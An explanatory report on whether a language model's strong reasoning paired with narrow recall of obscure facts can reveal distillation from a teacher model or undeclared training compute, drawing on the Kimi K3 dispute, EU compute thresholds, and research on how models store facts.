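# Factual Knowledge and Reasoning Skill as Evidence of How a Language Model Was Trained

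## The question: distilled model or undeclared training run?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its predictions fit an enormous body of writing. The model's training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and it gives a rough guide to what the model will be able to do. Distillation makes that guide less reliable. In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher, and so gains abilities that took somebody else's compute to produce. When a model is stronger than its declared compute would suggest, outsiders may suspect either distillation or a larger training run that the developer didn't disclose. They can rarely inspect the training, but they can usually question the finished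 model. One proposal for telling the two explanations apart is to compare the model's skill at reasoning with its recall of obscure facts.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, described it as approaching the leading US systems despite Moonshot's comparatively limited computing resources. The White House offered two explanations. Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that Moonshot had distilled K3 from Fable, a model made by the US company Anthropic. He also wrote that Moonshot had bought servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used more of them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The US bars the sale of those chips to Chinese firms. Shen (2026),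 in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quoted researchers who saw no evidence of distillation, some of whom pointed to K3's technical innovations. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on his company's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

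### What a training run consists of

A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model reads text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. In pretraining, it predicts each next token in trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly after every error. Mid-training continues this for a shorter time on selected, high-quality text, such as mathematics. Post-training then turns the text predictor into a usable assistant, partly by training it to imitate good example answers and partly through reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The software vendor MindStudio says on its blog that a full RL run for a leading model involves tens of millions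 of attempts, though the blog is a weak source for such numbers.

For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, a simple approximation gives the training compute:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Running a token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Sending the error backward to work out the corrections takes about four more. The European Commission (2025) gives an example in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models of training with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which requires 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

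Compute does not determine a model's size, because a developer can use it for more parameters or more text. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 600 million parameters that used 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly twice as much as the model with 3.8 billion, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for those the formula should count only the active parameters. A calculation from pretraining tokens also omits any later RL, so a developer could report the parameter count and pretraining text truthfully and still leave out a lot of compute.

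### Four explanations that can overlap

Suppose a developer declares a certain amount of training compute, and the model performs like others that took ten times as much. One explanation is distillation, in which the developer trained the model on the outputs of a stronger teacher. Another is hidden pretraining, in which the real run used more parameters, more tokens or both, perhaps on chips the developer was not supposed to have. The developer may instead have pretrained the model as declared and then done far more RL than it disclosed. It may also have hidden nothing, since cleaner text, a better architecture or a more efficient training procedure can produce a more capable model with the same compute.

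More than one of these explanations can be true, and Kratsios alleged two of them in the same post. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that large-scale extraction itself requires advanced chips. A student model still needs compute to process its teacher's output. The question is therefore partly how much distillation and how much undeclared compute went into a model.

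### Three forms of distillation

In testimony to the US Senate's judiciary committee, Toner (2026) defined distillation as prompting one model for outputs that can serve as training data for another. This is the most common form, but engineers also use the word for two others, and the three require different access to the teacher model.

Matching output probabilities gives the student the most information of any distillation method. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "the lighthouse stands on a", a teacher might give 60% to "rock", 25% to "cliff" and very little to "spoon". Ordinary text shows the student only the word somebody wrote, whereas the probabilities show how plausible each alternative was. Training reduces the gap between the two models' probabilities, usually measured as the sum of p × log(p/q) over all tokens, where p is the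 teacher's probability and q the student's. This requires the full list of probabilities, which companies that sell access to a model seldom provide, so developers use the method mostly on their own models or on models whose parameters anyone can download.

Training on generated text needs no such access. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, which is to send prompts to the teacher, collect its answers, and fine-tune a base model on the prompts and answers. Any paying customer can do this. The most useful text is the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its final answer, so several companies now show customers only a summary of it, and much of the dispute between laboratories is about attempts to obtain the original reasoning.

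A developer can also have the student write its own answers and the teacher correct them, which is called on-policy distillation. As MindStudio describes it, the teacher scores each token of the student's answer by the probability it would have given that token, and training steers the student away from tokens that score badly. This corrects the mistakes the student actually makes, which a fixed set of teacher answers might not cover. Token-by-token scoring again needs the teacher's probabilities, but a cruder version works through a paid service. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had Anthropic's model Claude grade answers against a rubric and used the grades as the reward for reinforcement learning (RL). A student trained that way imitates no text, which makes distillation hard to distinguish from RL.

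### Facts, reasoning and the proposed inference

Factual recall means answering a factual question from the model's own parameters, without search or documents. For example, if a model is asked who designed the Skerryvore lighthouse, off the west coast of Scotland, and has not stored the name Alan Stevenson, it cannot work out the answer by thinking longer. This is also close to what researchers call a long-tail fact, one that very few training documents state. Reasoning skill means solving problems whose answers a model can work out in steps, as in mathematics and code. For example, to count the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5, a model can subtract the 500 multiples of 2 and the 200 multiples of 5, then add back the 100 multiples of 10 that it subtracted twice, which leaves 400.

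The argument for inferring a model's origin from its reasoning skill and factual knowledge is that models acquire the two differently. Methods of reasoning are few and general. Adding back what one has subtracted twice, for example, helps solve thousands of problems. Every worked solution shows its full method, so a few million answers from a strong teacher can show a student most of the methods. Obscure facts are numerous and separate, and knowing who built the Skerryvore lighthouse doesn't help a model know who built another. A model has to see each such fact in its training text, generally more than once, and have enough parameters to store it. Nobody could ask a teacher for all of them, and the companies accused of distilling do not appear to have tried, since the campaigns Anthropic described targeted agentic reasoning (planning and acting over many steps), tool use and coding. Broad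 recall therefore has to come from a large model and a long pretraining run. On this argument, strong reasoning with narrow knowledge suggests that a model learned from a teacher, while strength in both suggests large-scale training, whatever the developer declared.

Anthropic has published some support for the premise about reasoning. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own experiments, distillation can bring significant gains in coding, agentic tasks and logical reasoning with fewer exchanges than Anthropic's rivals had collected, and that the gains can carry over to subjects the exchanges barely mention. Anthropic is a party to the dispute, but this finding does not make the company look good, since it implies that stopping part of a campaign may not protect much.

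The premise about facts is more contentious. In the industry's own definition, from the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the student replicates the "knowledge and capabilities" of its teacher "with minimal performance loss". If knowledge transfers as readily as skill, an investigator can't infer anything about a teacher from narrow recall. Hidden RL also complicates the inference, because practice on problems with checkable answers could plausibly improve reasoning while leaving factual knowledge much the same. A developer who concealed a huge RL run might then have a model with the same strong reasoning and narrow recall that are supposed to indicate distillation.

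### Who needs the answer

Regulators care about the difference because some of their rules depend on how much training compute a developer declares. Under the EU's AI Act, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP generally counts as general-purpose, and one trained with more than 10²⁵ falls into the more strictly regulated class of models with systemic risk. By the formula above, a dense model of 46 billion parameters would reach 10²⁵ FLOP after training on 36 trillion tokens.

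For that higher threshold, the European Commission wants providers to add up all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, within an error margin of 30%. Its rules include only part of the compute behind distillation. If the training data includes synthetic text that is not publicly accessible, the provider must count the forward passes that produced it, including those for discarded samples. A provider that generated 100 samples and kept 10 must count all 100. It need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic text, to run experiments that taught its staff a more efficient technique, or to train the parent model used in distillation.

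A rough calculation shows how much this leaves out. Anthropic attributed over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July 2026. If each answer was a thousand tokens long and the teacher used a trillion parameters per token, at two operations per parameter, the teacher's forward passes would have taken about 4.6 × 10²² FLOP. That is less than half a percent of the 10²⁵ threshold, and answers ten times as long would still come to less than 5%. The teacher's own training is not counted, though it may have taken many times the threshold. The Commission states no exception for answers bought from another company, but a buyer who does not know the teacher's size could not do this calculation with any confidence.

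A distilled model can therefore be much stronger than its accurately declared compute suggests, whereas a hidden training run makes the declaration false. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It may also demand information and evaluate models itself. Any agreement between companies or states to limit training compute would face the same difficulty, because inspectors would have to distinguish hidden training runs from distillation.

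The laboratories want to know for commercial reasons. In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had evaded its access restrictions to harvest outputs, and Google documented similar attempts against its Gemini models, according to Just Security. The same month, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories and attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone. The NSA, CISA and FBI named six firms in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) and described distillation as the core of their development strategy. On September 30 OpenAI also accused Moonshot, as Ruberry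 (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, gave the count as 16,000 extraction requests across 4,000 accounts.

The practice is not confined to China. Elon Musk, asked in a California court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, answered "Partly" and called it general practice among AI companies, according to DSHR's Blog (2026). Washington, however, is concerned with foreign rivals. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish unauthorized extraction, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). How a model was trained also matters for export policy. Anthropic argued that much of China's rapid progress rests on extracted capabilities, and that observers misread this progress as proof that innovation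 defeats chip controls. If K3's strength comes mainly from restricted chips in Thailand, the controls have been evaded, but if it comes from better methods, the controls achieve less than their supporters hope.

The evidence behind the complaints comes almost entirely from the companies' own servers, such as network addresses, payment records and request metadata. These records can show that a rival collected outputs, but not how much of the rival's finished model came from those outputs. Outsiders also cannot check the records. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, observed that OpenAI offered no hard evidence that the people it accused belonged to Moonshot. An independent investigator has only the model itself to examine, and Rawat and colleagues found that identifying the teacher from the model is very hard without an earlier version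 for comparison.

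## How facts are stored: parameters, repetition and training tokens

The argument that narrow knowledge points to distillation depends on the assumptions that storing each obscure fact uses some of a model's parameter capacity, and that the fact must appear repeatedly in training for the model to learn it. Researchers have measured both, mostly by training small models on invented facts. The numbers of parameters and training tokens also determine the compute of a pretraining run, so a model's knowledge might provide some evidence about each.

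### Counting knowledge in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a fact with more possible values takes more bits to store. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a test that estimates model size from obscure facts, uses founding years as an example. If all one knows is that a founding year lies between 1500 and 2025, there are about 500 candidates, and a model has to store about 9 bits to identify the right one.

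Nobody knows how many such bits a collection of web pages contains. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by using invented people. They gave each person a random name from 160 million possible combinations, along with a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. The employer determined a sixth attribute, the city of work. Sentence templates turned these into short biographies. The attributes have about 2 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations, so each person's attributes carry log₂(2 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 47.6 bits, none of which a model can guess from the rest of the data.

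They trained models from scratch on the biographies and measured how well each one predicted the words that carry information. The measure is the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct text. They added up the loss on names and attribute values and ignored the filler around them. Let N be the number of people, P the number of parameters, N₀ the number of possible names and S₀ the number of possible attribute combinations. Let p₁ and p₂ be the average loss on a name and on a person's attributes. Then

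bits stored per parameter = [N × log₂(N₀/e^p₁) + N × log₂(S₀/e^p₂)] / P

If the model predicts every attribute perfectly, p₂ is zero and the attributes contribute the full 47.6 bits per person. If its predictions are no better than chance, p₂ equals the natural logarithm of S₀ and the attributes contribute nothing. Names add less, about 7 bits per person in a dataset of a million people, because even a perfect model can't predict whose biography comes next.

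After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter. This held for models of 1 million to 500 million parameters, whether deep or wide, and for 10,000 to 10 million people. No model exceeded 2.3 bits per parameter, and models learned nearly all the facts when storing them required no more than 1.8. Because the templates varied, a model might see the same birth date in a thousand wordings, so an exposure is different from a pass through the data. The variety matters because the same researchers had found that models can memorize a biography in one fixed wording and still fail almost every question about it. To check that the stored facts were usable, they fine-tuned models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The models could use most of the knowledge to answer questions, though models at the limit of their capacity lost about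 a sixth.

With only 100 exposures per fact, the models stored less, about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the parameters to 8-bit numbers after training barely reduced capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested a sparse model that used 8.8% of its parameters on each token but stored only 1.3 times less per parameter than a dense one. By these figures, a sparse model could hold several times as many facts as a dense model trained with the same compute.

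Junk text did much more damage. Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven-eighths of the training tokens with biographies from a pool of 100 million other people, so large that most of them never appeared. The useful facts still got their 100 exposures each, but the models stored 20 times less of them. Raising the useful exposures to 300, 600 and 1,000 narrowed the shortfall to factors of 3, 1.5 and 1.3. Junk that kept repeating facts about the same thousand people did no harm. Adding a marker at the start of every useful biography, comparable to a web address, reduced the 20-fold loss to a factor of 2. These results make it harder to infer training compute from a model's knowledge, because the run with junk used eight times the tokens, and so eight times the compute, but left the model knowing far fewer of the useful facts.

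### Memorization and generalization

A model that gives the right value for 2 to the power of 100 may have stored the number or worked it out. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) aims to measure only what a model has stored. It uses the fact that the higher the probability a model assigns a string, the shorter the code needed to write the string down. The paper defines a string as memorized to the extent that the model shortens this code beyond what general knowledge of such strings would allow. To represent that general knowledge, it uses a reference model that has learned the general patterns but not the particular data.

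Random data separates memorization from generalization exactly, because it has no general patterns to learn. Morris and colleagues generated strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. They trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on increasingly large sets of strings. The models memorized small sets completely, but beyond a certain set size the total amount memorized stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to roughly 36,000 strings. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

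Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment on web text, with a larger model trained on far more text as one of the references. The models memorized individual passages until they ran out of capacity. After that they stored less about each passage and predicted unseen text better, which Morris and colleagues attribute to the need to share information between passages. Current models are far past this point. One example in the paper has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which at 3.6 bits per parameter leaves about 0.002 bits of storage per token.

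The gap between 2 and 3.6 bits has no settled explanation. Morris and colleagues say that the lower figure came from an estimate by quantization (rounding the parameters), but Allen-Zhu and Li derived it from the loss on their biographies and tested quantization separately. The difference between the tasks is a more likely cause. The biography models also had to learn English sentences and find a person's employer from a name that could appear anywhere in the text, while the random strings contained nothing else to learn. The amount of repetition differed too. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps on 2,048 strings at a time, so they repeated a set of 100,000 strings about 20,000 times, whereas the biographies were repeated 1,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li doubted that longer training would raise their figure. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar random-data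 test that gave only 0.78 to 0.83 bits for another family of small transformers, the standard type of language model.

The constant therefore varies more than fourfold with the setup, so dividing a model's knowledge by it won't give the model's parameter count. In all the experiments, though, capacity grows linearly with model size.

### Room for Wikipedia

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia has 4.5 billion words and that English textbooks have fewer than 16 billion words of non-overlapping content. They believe the two together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. The word counts are better supported than the figure in bits, because nobody has measured how many bits of knowledge the text contains.

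In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models on facts from Wikidata, a public database of statements such as who wrote which book. They estimated that a model would need a trillion parameters to memorize all of the roughly 15 billion statements, even if it went through them 100 times. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model would hold about 105 million statements, or 0.7% of the database. The estimate is a large extrapolation, since the largest model in the study had half a billion parameters.

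Real models of this size store much less than Wikipedia contains, let alone Wikidata. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the authors, titles and dates against bibliographic databases. Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger models also fail on rare facts. BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, could in principle hold 25 times the Wikipedia-and-textbook estimate, but it correctly answered only a quarter of trivia questions that had about ten relevant documents in its training data.

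The evidence on how models learn facts suggests that they never learn many obscure ones. A model could also fill its capacity and still do badly on factual tests, though, because its parameters hold grammar, code and countless facts that no test covers.

### How often a model has to see a fact

The BLOOM result comes from Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They used software that links names in a text to entries in a database, ran it over 2.1 terabytes of training data, and counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For the question of where Dante was born, a relevant document mentions both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B's accuracy rose from 25% on questions with about 10 relevant documents to more than 55% on questions with 10,000.

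Kandpal and colleagues found that questions about rare facts were not harder for people. When given the background text, people answered most accurately on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. To test directly whether a model's accuracy depends on the number of relevant documents, the researchers trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters on a web corpus, then trained another on the same corpus after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had lost many documents. It hardly changed on questions with few documents, because the original model had already been getting those wrong.

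Counting relevant documents overstates how often a model is exposed to a fact. Of 300 such documents the researchers read, only a third contained enough to answer the question. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) suggests this overcounting as one reason facts in real corpora seem to need more repetition than invented ones. In its own experiment, which added invented facts to the pretraining text of models with 360 million parameters, accuracy rose quickly up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000.

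Lu and Zhang (2026) give the most detailed evidence on very rare facts in *What the Loss Curve Misses*. They scattered the biographies of 20,000 invented people through a billion tokens of educational web text, with each person appearing 1 to 256 times, and trained small models on the mixture. The models rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% to 80% as exposures increased from about 10 to 100.

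Lu and colleagues tested repetition with a table of 10 million real companies, presenting each entry as a bare statement. They defined capacity as the largest number of facts that a model could reproduce with at least 95% accuracy. Capacity rose with the number of passes through the data and levelled off at about 1,000 passes. With fewer than about 35, the models could hardly memorize anything to that standard. Pretraining usually goes through its text once, so a model is exposed only a few times to a fact that appears in a few documents.

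In the same study, facts that appeared more often also crowded out rarer ones. Later facts overwrote earlier ones almost completely. A model that had memorized 76% of a set of book authors got none of them right after further training on company locations. Learning to classify sentences alongside the facts also reduced the number of facts memorized, so skills use some of the same capacity as facts.

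### Learning and forgetting during pretraining

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked how a model learned individual facts. They used OLMo, an open model whose developers published its training data and copies saved during training. They continued pretraining copies that had trained on about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, adding passages about fictional people and events. In the main experiments, each passage appeared ten times, once every 100 steps. After every step, they measured the probability the model gave to the right words in test sentences.

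Each exposure produced a small gain, which then faded as the model trained on other text. The fraction retained fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps since the exposure. A model learns a fact when exposures come often enough for the gains to build up faster than they fade. Chang and colleagues infer that there is a maximum interval between exposures, which they call the learnability threshold, beyond which the model will not learn the fact however long it trains. They estimated the threshold by extrapolating their forgetting curves and warn that it probably differs between kinds of fact. It also depends on the training procedure, since cutting the number of sequences per step from 2,048 to 128 made the estimated interval dozens of times shorter.

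The copies that had trained on more tokens learned no more from each exposure than the earlier ones, but a model with 7 billion parameters learned more than one with 1 billion. Larger models may therefore do better on rare facts partly because they learn faster, and not only because they can store more. This would fit the trend Kandpal and colleagues found across BLOOM models, where accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose almost linearly with the logarithm of parameter count.

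### Facts a model stores but cannot retrieve

A model's wrong answer does not prove that the model never stored the fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to distinguish facts a model never stored from facts it stored but could not produce on request. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, wrote ten questions or tasks for each, and collected about 4.5 million responses from 13 models.

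To test storage, they gave a model the Wikipedia passage leading up to a fact, about 100 words long, and asked it to complete the fact or answer a question about it. They counted a fact as stored if most of the model's eight attempts at either task were right. To test retrieval, they left out the passage and asked four questions, two worded in the same direction as the original text and two in reverse. For example, one question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and another asks where Oasis played its first gig. A model had to pass all four. They tested retrieval with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer, which they call "thinking".

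The strongest models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to retrieve 26% to 34%, and with thinking 11% to 12%. A fact's popularity affected retrieval much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without thinking, it could retrieve 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored but only 63.3% of the rare ones. In the models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not produce directly, and at most a fifth of those they had not stored.

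In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. In the smallest of these models, a wrong answer usually means that the fact is missing. As models grew, a larger share of their errors were failures to retrieve facts they had stored, reaching more than 70% in OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

Some of the gap between storage and retrieval comes from the definitions, because a model counts as having stored a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but counts as knowing it only if it answers all four questions correctly. The passage might also help a model guess, although the researchers picked facts they judged hard to guess. The larger limitation, which Calderon and colleagues acknowledge, is that all the facts came from Wikipedia. Developers are likely to favor even rarely viewed Wikipedia pages in pretraining, so the figures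 are weak evidence about facts found only in a few local newspapers or old directories.

A recall score therefore depends on both whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can retrieve it. A developer may raise a model's score on factual questions by training it to reason at length, without adding any documents to the pretraining data. Two models' recall scores are comparable only if both models answer with thinking or both answer without it.

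### Whether recall can reveal training tokens

Suppose an investigator knows a model's parameter count and suspects that the developer pretrained it on more tokens than declared. If the extra text had the same mix of content as the rest, the model would have seen every fact more often and should recall facts better than other models of its size. How much better depends on which facts the test covers.

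In the BLOOM results, accuracy was 30 points higher on questions with 10,000 relevant documents than on those with 10, or about 10 points for every tenfold increase. At that rate, doubling the training tokens would add about 3 points. Kandpal and colleagues likewise concluded that a dataset five times larger would usually bring only small gains. Recall rose much faster in Lu and Zhang's experiment, by 60 points between about 10 and 100 exposures, so a doubling could add about 18 points for facts within that range. A test built from such facts could detect a large hidden training run. Only the developer knows how often each fact occurs in its data, but a public corpus might be a reasonable guide, because the order of facts by frequency was nearly the same in the five corpora that Kandpal and colleagues compared, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97.

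Other differences between training runs could produce gaps of the same size. Lu and Zhang compared ordinary 16-bit training with a 4-bit method that saves computing time. On web text, the models trained in 4 bits needed 1.52 times as many exposures to reach the same recall, although their overall prediction error was only 2% higher. An investigator could mistake that difference for the effect of training on a third fewer tokens. The mix of text matters at least as much, as the junk experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li showed, and developers' data selection is a common cause of weak recall. The forgetting that Chang and colleagues measured also suggests that the mix matters. More text of the same mix adds exposures without bringing them closer together, so the rarest facts would stay below the learnability threshold in a run of any length.

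Evidence from full-sized models is thinner. Smith and colleagues fitted a formula to 16 dense models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, from four families:

recall quality = σ(α × log₁₀ P + β × log₁₀ S + γ)

Here P is the parameter count, S is the number of scholarly works on a topic, used as a proxy for how often the topic appears in training data, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. P and S explained 60% of the variation in recall. Within single model families they explained 74% to 94%, though each family had only three to six models. Models from the same developer usually share more data and training methods, which may explain the better fit.

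The formula does not include training tokens. Some of the 40% of variation that it leaves unexplained may come from them, but it could equally be due to the choice of text, the training method or the refusal policy, and the study cannot separate these causes. The direct test would be to train one architecture on, for example, 5, 10 and 20 trillion tokens of the same mix and compare recall of obscure facts. The controlled experiments come close to this only with small models and invented facts. They make it likely that, when a model's size is known, its recall partly reflects the number of pretraining tokens. But to estimate that number from a recall score, an investigator would have to guess the developer's data mix, and a wrong guess could easily hide a doubling of the tokens.

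## What a student takes from its teacher

Anyone who infers a model's origin from its narrow recall assumes that distillation passes on reasoning far more readily than facts. He, Yen and colleagues (2026) tested this most directly in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*. They trained small models on the same text with and without a teacher, then compared their reasoning and recall. Distillation from the start of pretraining improved both, while distillation in mid-training improved reasoning but slowed the learning of facts.

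### Imitating the teacher's probabilities

He and colleagues used OLMo-2, the successor to the open model in which Chang and colleagues tracked individual facts. The students all had about 1.5 billion parameters, a size that OLMo-2's developers call 1B. The teachers were post-trained OLMo-2 models in the 1B, 7B and 13B sizes. In the pretraining experiment, the students started from random parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. In the mid-training experiment, they had already been pretrained on 4 trillion tokens and trained on another 60 billion. Both experiments used the same mixture of web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers, forum answers, instruction examples and mathematics, so the text can't explain the difference in results.

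The students learned by minimizing a mixture of two losses:

loss = (1 − α) × next-token loss + α × imitation loss

The next-token loss is the one used in ordinary training. The imitation loss measures the gap between the teacher's probabilities, p, and the student's, q. α sets the strength of the imitation, from 0, where the student trains normally, to 1, where it only copies the teacher. He et al. tried five values of α and a reversed imitation loss that swaps p and q.

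Six tests measured reasoning, including GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Three sets of open questions measured factual recall: TriviaQA, made up of quiz questions; Natural Questions, which people had typed into Google; and SimpleQA, which OpenAI selected to be hard for language models.

In pretraining, moderate imitation improved both reasoning and recall with all three teachers. Recall began to fall only when α was high, especially with the reversed loss. In mid-training, imitation again improved reasoning, but recall was lower than with ordinary training at every setting. The table gives scores in percent for α = 0.5, directly after mid-training and after all the models received the same post-training.

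| 1B student | GSM8K | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training | 3.2 | 52.5 | 21.0 | 8.0 |
| Ordinary mid-training | 40.4 | 56.7 | 25.5 | 8.7 |
| Distilled from 7B teacher | 57.8 | 53.9 | 24.7 | 8.4 |
| Distilled from 13B teacher | 52.7 | 54.2 | 24.7 | 8.1 |
| Ordinary, after post-training | 67.0 | 53.3 | 21.6 | 7.5 |
| Distilled from 7B, after post-training | 76.2 | 51.9 | 22.2 | 8.1 |
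| Distilled from 13B, after post-training | 72.1 | 54.1 | 23.2 | 8.0 |

After mid-training, the student distilled from the 7B teacher scored 17 points higher on GSM8K than the ordinary student, but averaged 29.0% on the three recall tests against the ordinary student's 30.3%. The recall gap was slightly larger with the reversed loss, at up to 1.8 points. The distilled students learned facts more slowly during mid-training rather than forgetting them. On TriviaQA, the student with the 7B teacher gained 1.4 points over its starting score, while the ordinary student gained 4.2.

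Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge moved the other way. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, the student distilled from the 7B teacher scored 49.5% and the ordinary student 43.6%. A model that reasons better can rule out wrong options, but that ability doesn't help when it has to produce a name or date by itself. An investigator who measured knowledge with multiple-choice exams might therefore conclude that the distilled student knew more.

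He and colleagues repeated the experiment with SmolLM2, another open family, using a 360-million-parameter student and a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher. The results were noisier but showed the same difference between pretraining and mid-training. Few developers publish the intermediate copies, data and recipes that such an experiment requires, so the evidence comes from two families of small models. The tests also contain few truly obscure facts that a model of this size could know. All the students scored between 7% and 9% on SimpleQA, which is too low for the test to show much about whether distillation helped or hurt. Nobody has measured the effect on long-tail facts in a student large enough to store many of them.

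Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, tested the same kind of mixed loss more widely in pretraining. They paired a student of 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens, with 24 teachers that had 0.7 to 8 billion parameters and had trained on 10 to 300 billion tokens. With α tuned for each teacher, every teacher trained on at least 30 billion tokens raised the student's average on 15 benchmarks, including teachers smaller than the student. None of the benchmarks tests open recall, so the study supports a general benefit from distillation in pretraining but does not confirm the gain in factual knowledge.

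Its more useful result for questions of origin is that a student can benefit from a teacher no stronger than itself. A teacher with the same size and token count as the student, but a different random seed, raised the student's average by 1.5%. A teacher of the same size trained on 300 billion tokens raised it by 4.3%, while an 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on as many tokens raised it by only 2.8%. He and colleagues likewise found that the 7B teacher generally helped more than the 13B one. A developer can therefore gain from distilling its own earlier, weaker models, and the size of the gain is a poor guide to the teacher's strength.

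### Why rare facts get a weaker learning signal

He and colleagues attribute the slower learning of facts to how sharply the teacher's probabilities single out one token. They measured this with entropy, the sum of −p × log(p) over all tokens. Entropy is zero if the teacher gives all its probability to one token, and it grows as the probability spreads out. Researchers call a teacher confident when its entropy is low. After "7 × 8 =", a good teacher puts nearly all its probability on "56". After "the lighthouse was designed by", it may spread its probability over dozens of surnames.

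Over about 107,000 tokens from 240 documents, the teachers' predictions had lower entropy on mathematics and instruction examples than on web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers and forum answers. A random token from the first group had lower entropy than a random token from the second 74% to 83% of the time, depending on the teacher's size and stage of training. For four recent models from other families, the figure was 70% to 77%. In every kind of text, the teacher's top choice matched the real next token more often when the prediction's entropy was low.

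The facts the student had not yet learned were mostly those on which the teacher's entropy was high. The researchers sorted the questions from the three recall tests into five equal groups by the teacher's entropy at the first token of the answer, then checked which answers a normally trained student could begin correctly. By the end of pretraining, the student had learned 67% of the facts in the lowest-entropy group and 5% of those in the highest. This is probably because facts that few documents mention are hard for both models to learn, as Kandpal and colleagues found for much larger models.

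Imitation then weakens the signal from which the student could learn these remaining facts. Let q be the probability that the student gives to the right answer and p the probability that the teacher gives to it. Leaving out an adjustment called temperature, which flattens both models' probabilities before comparing them, the push toward the right answer is

ordinary training: 1 − q

mixed loss: (1 − α) × (1 − q) + α × (p − q)

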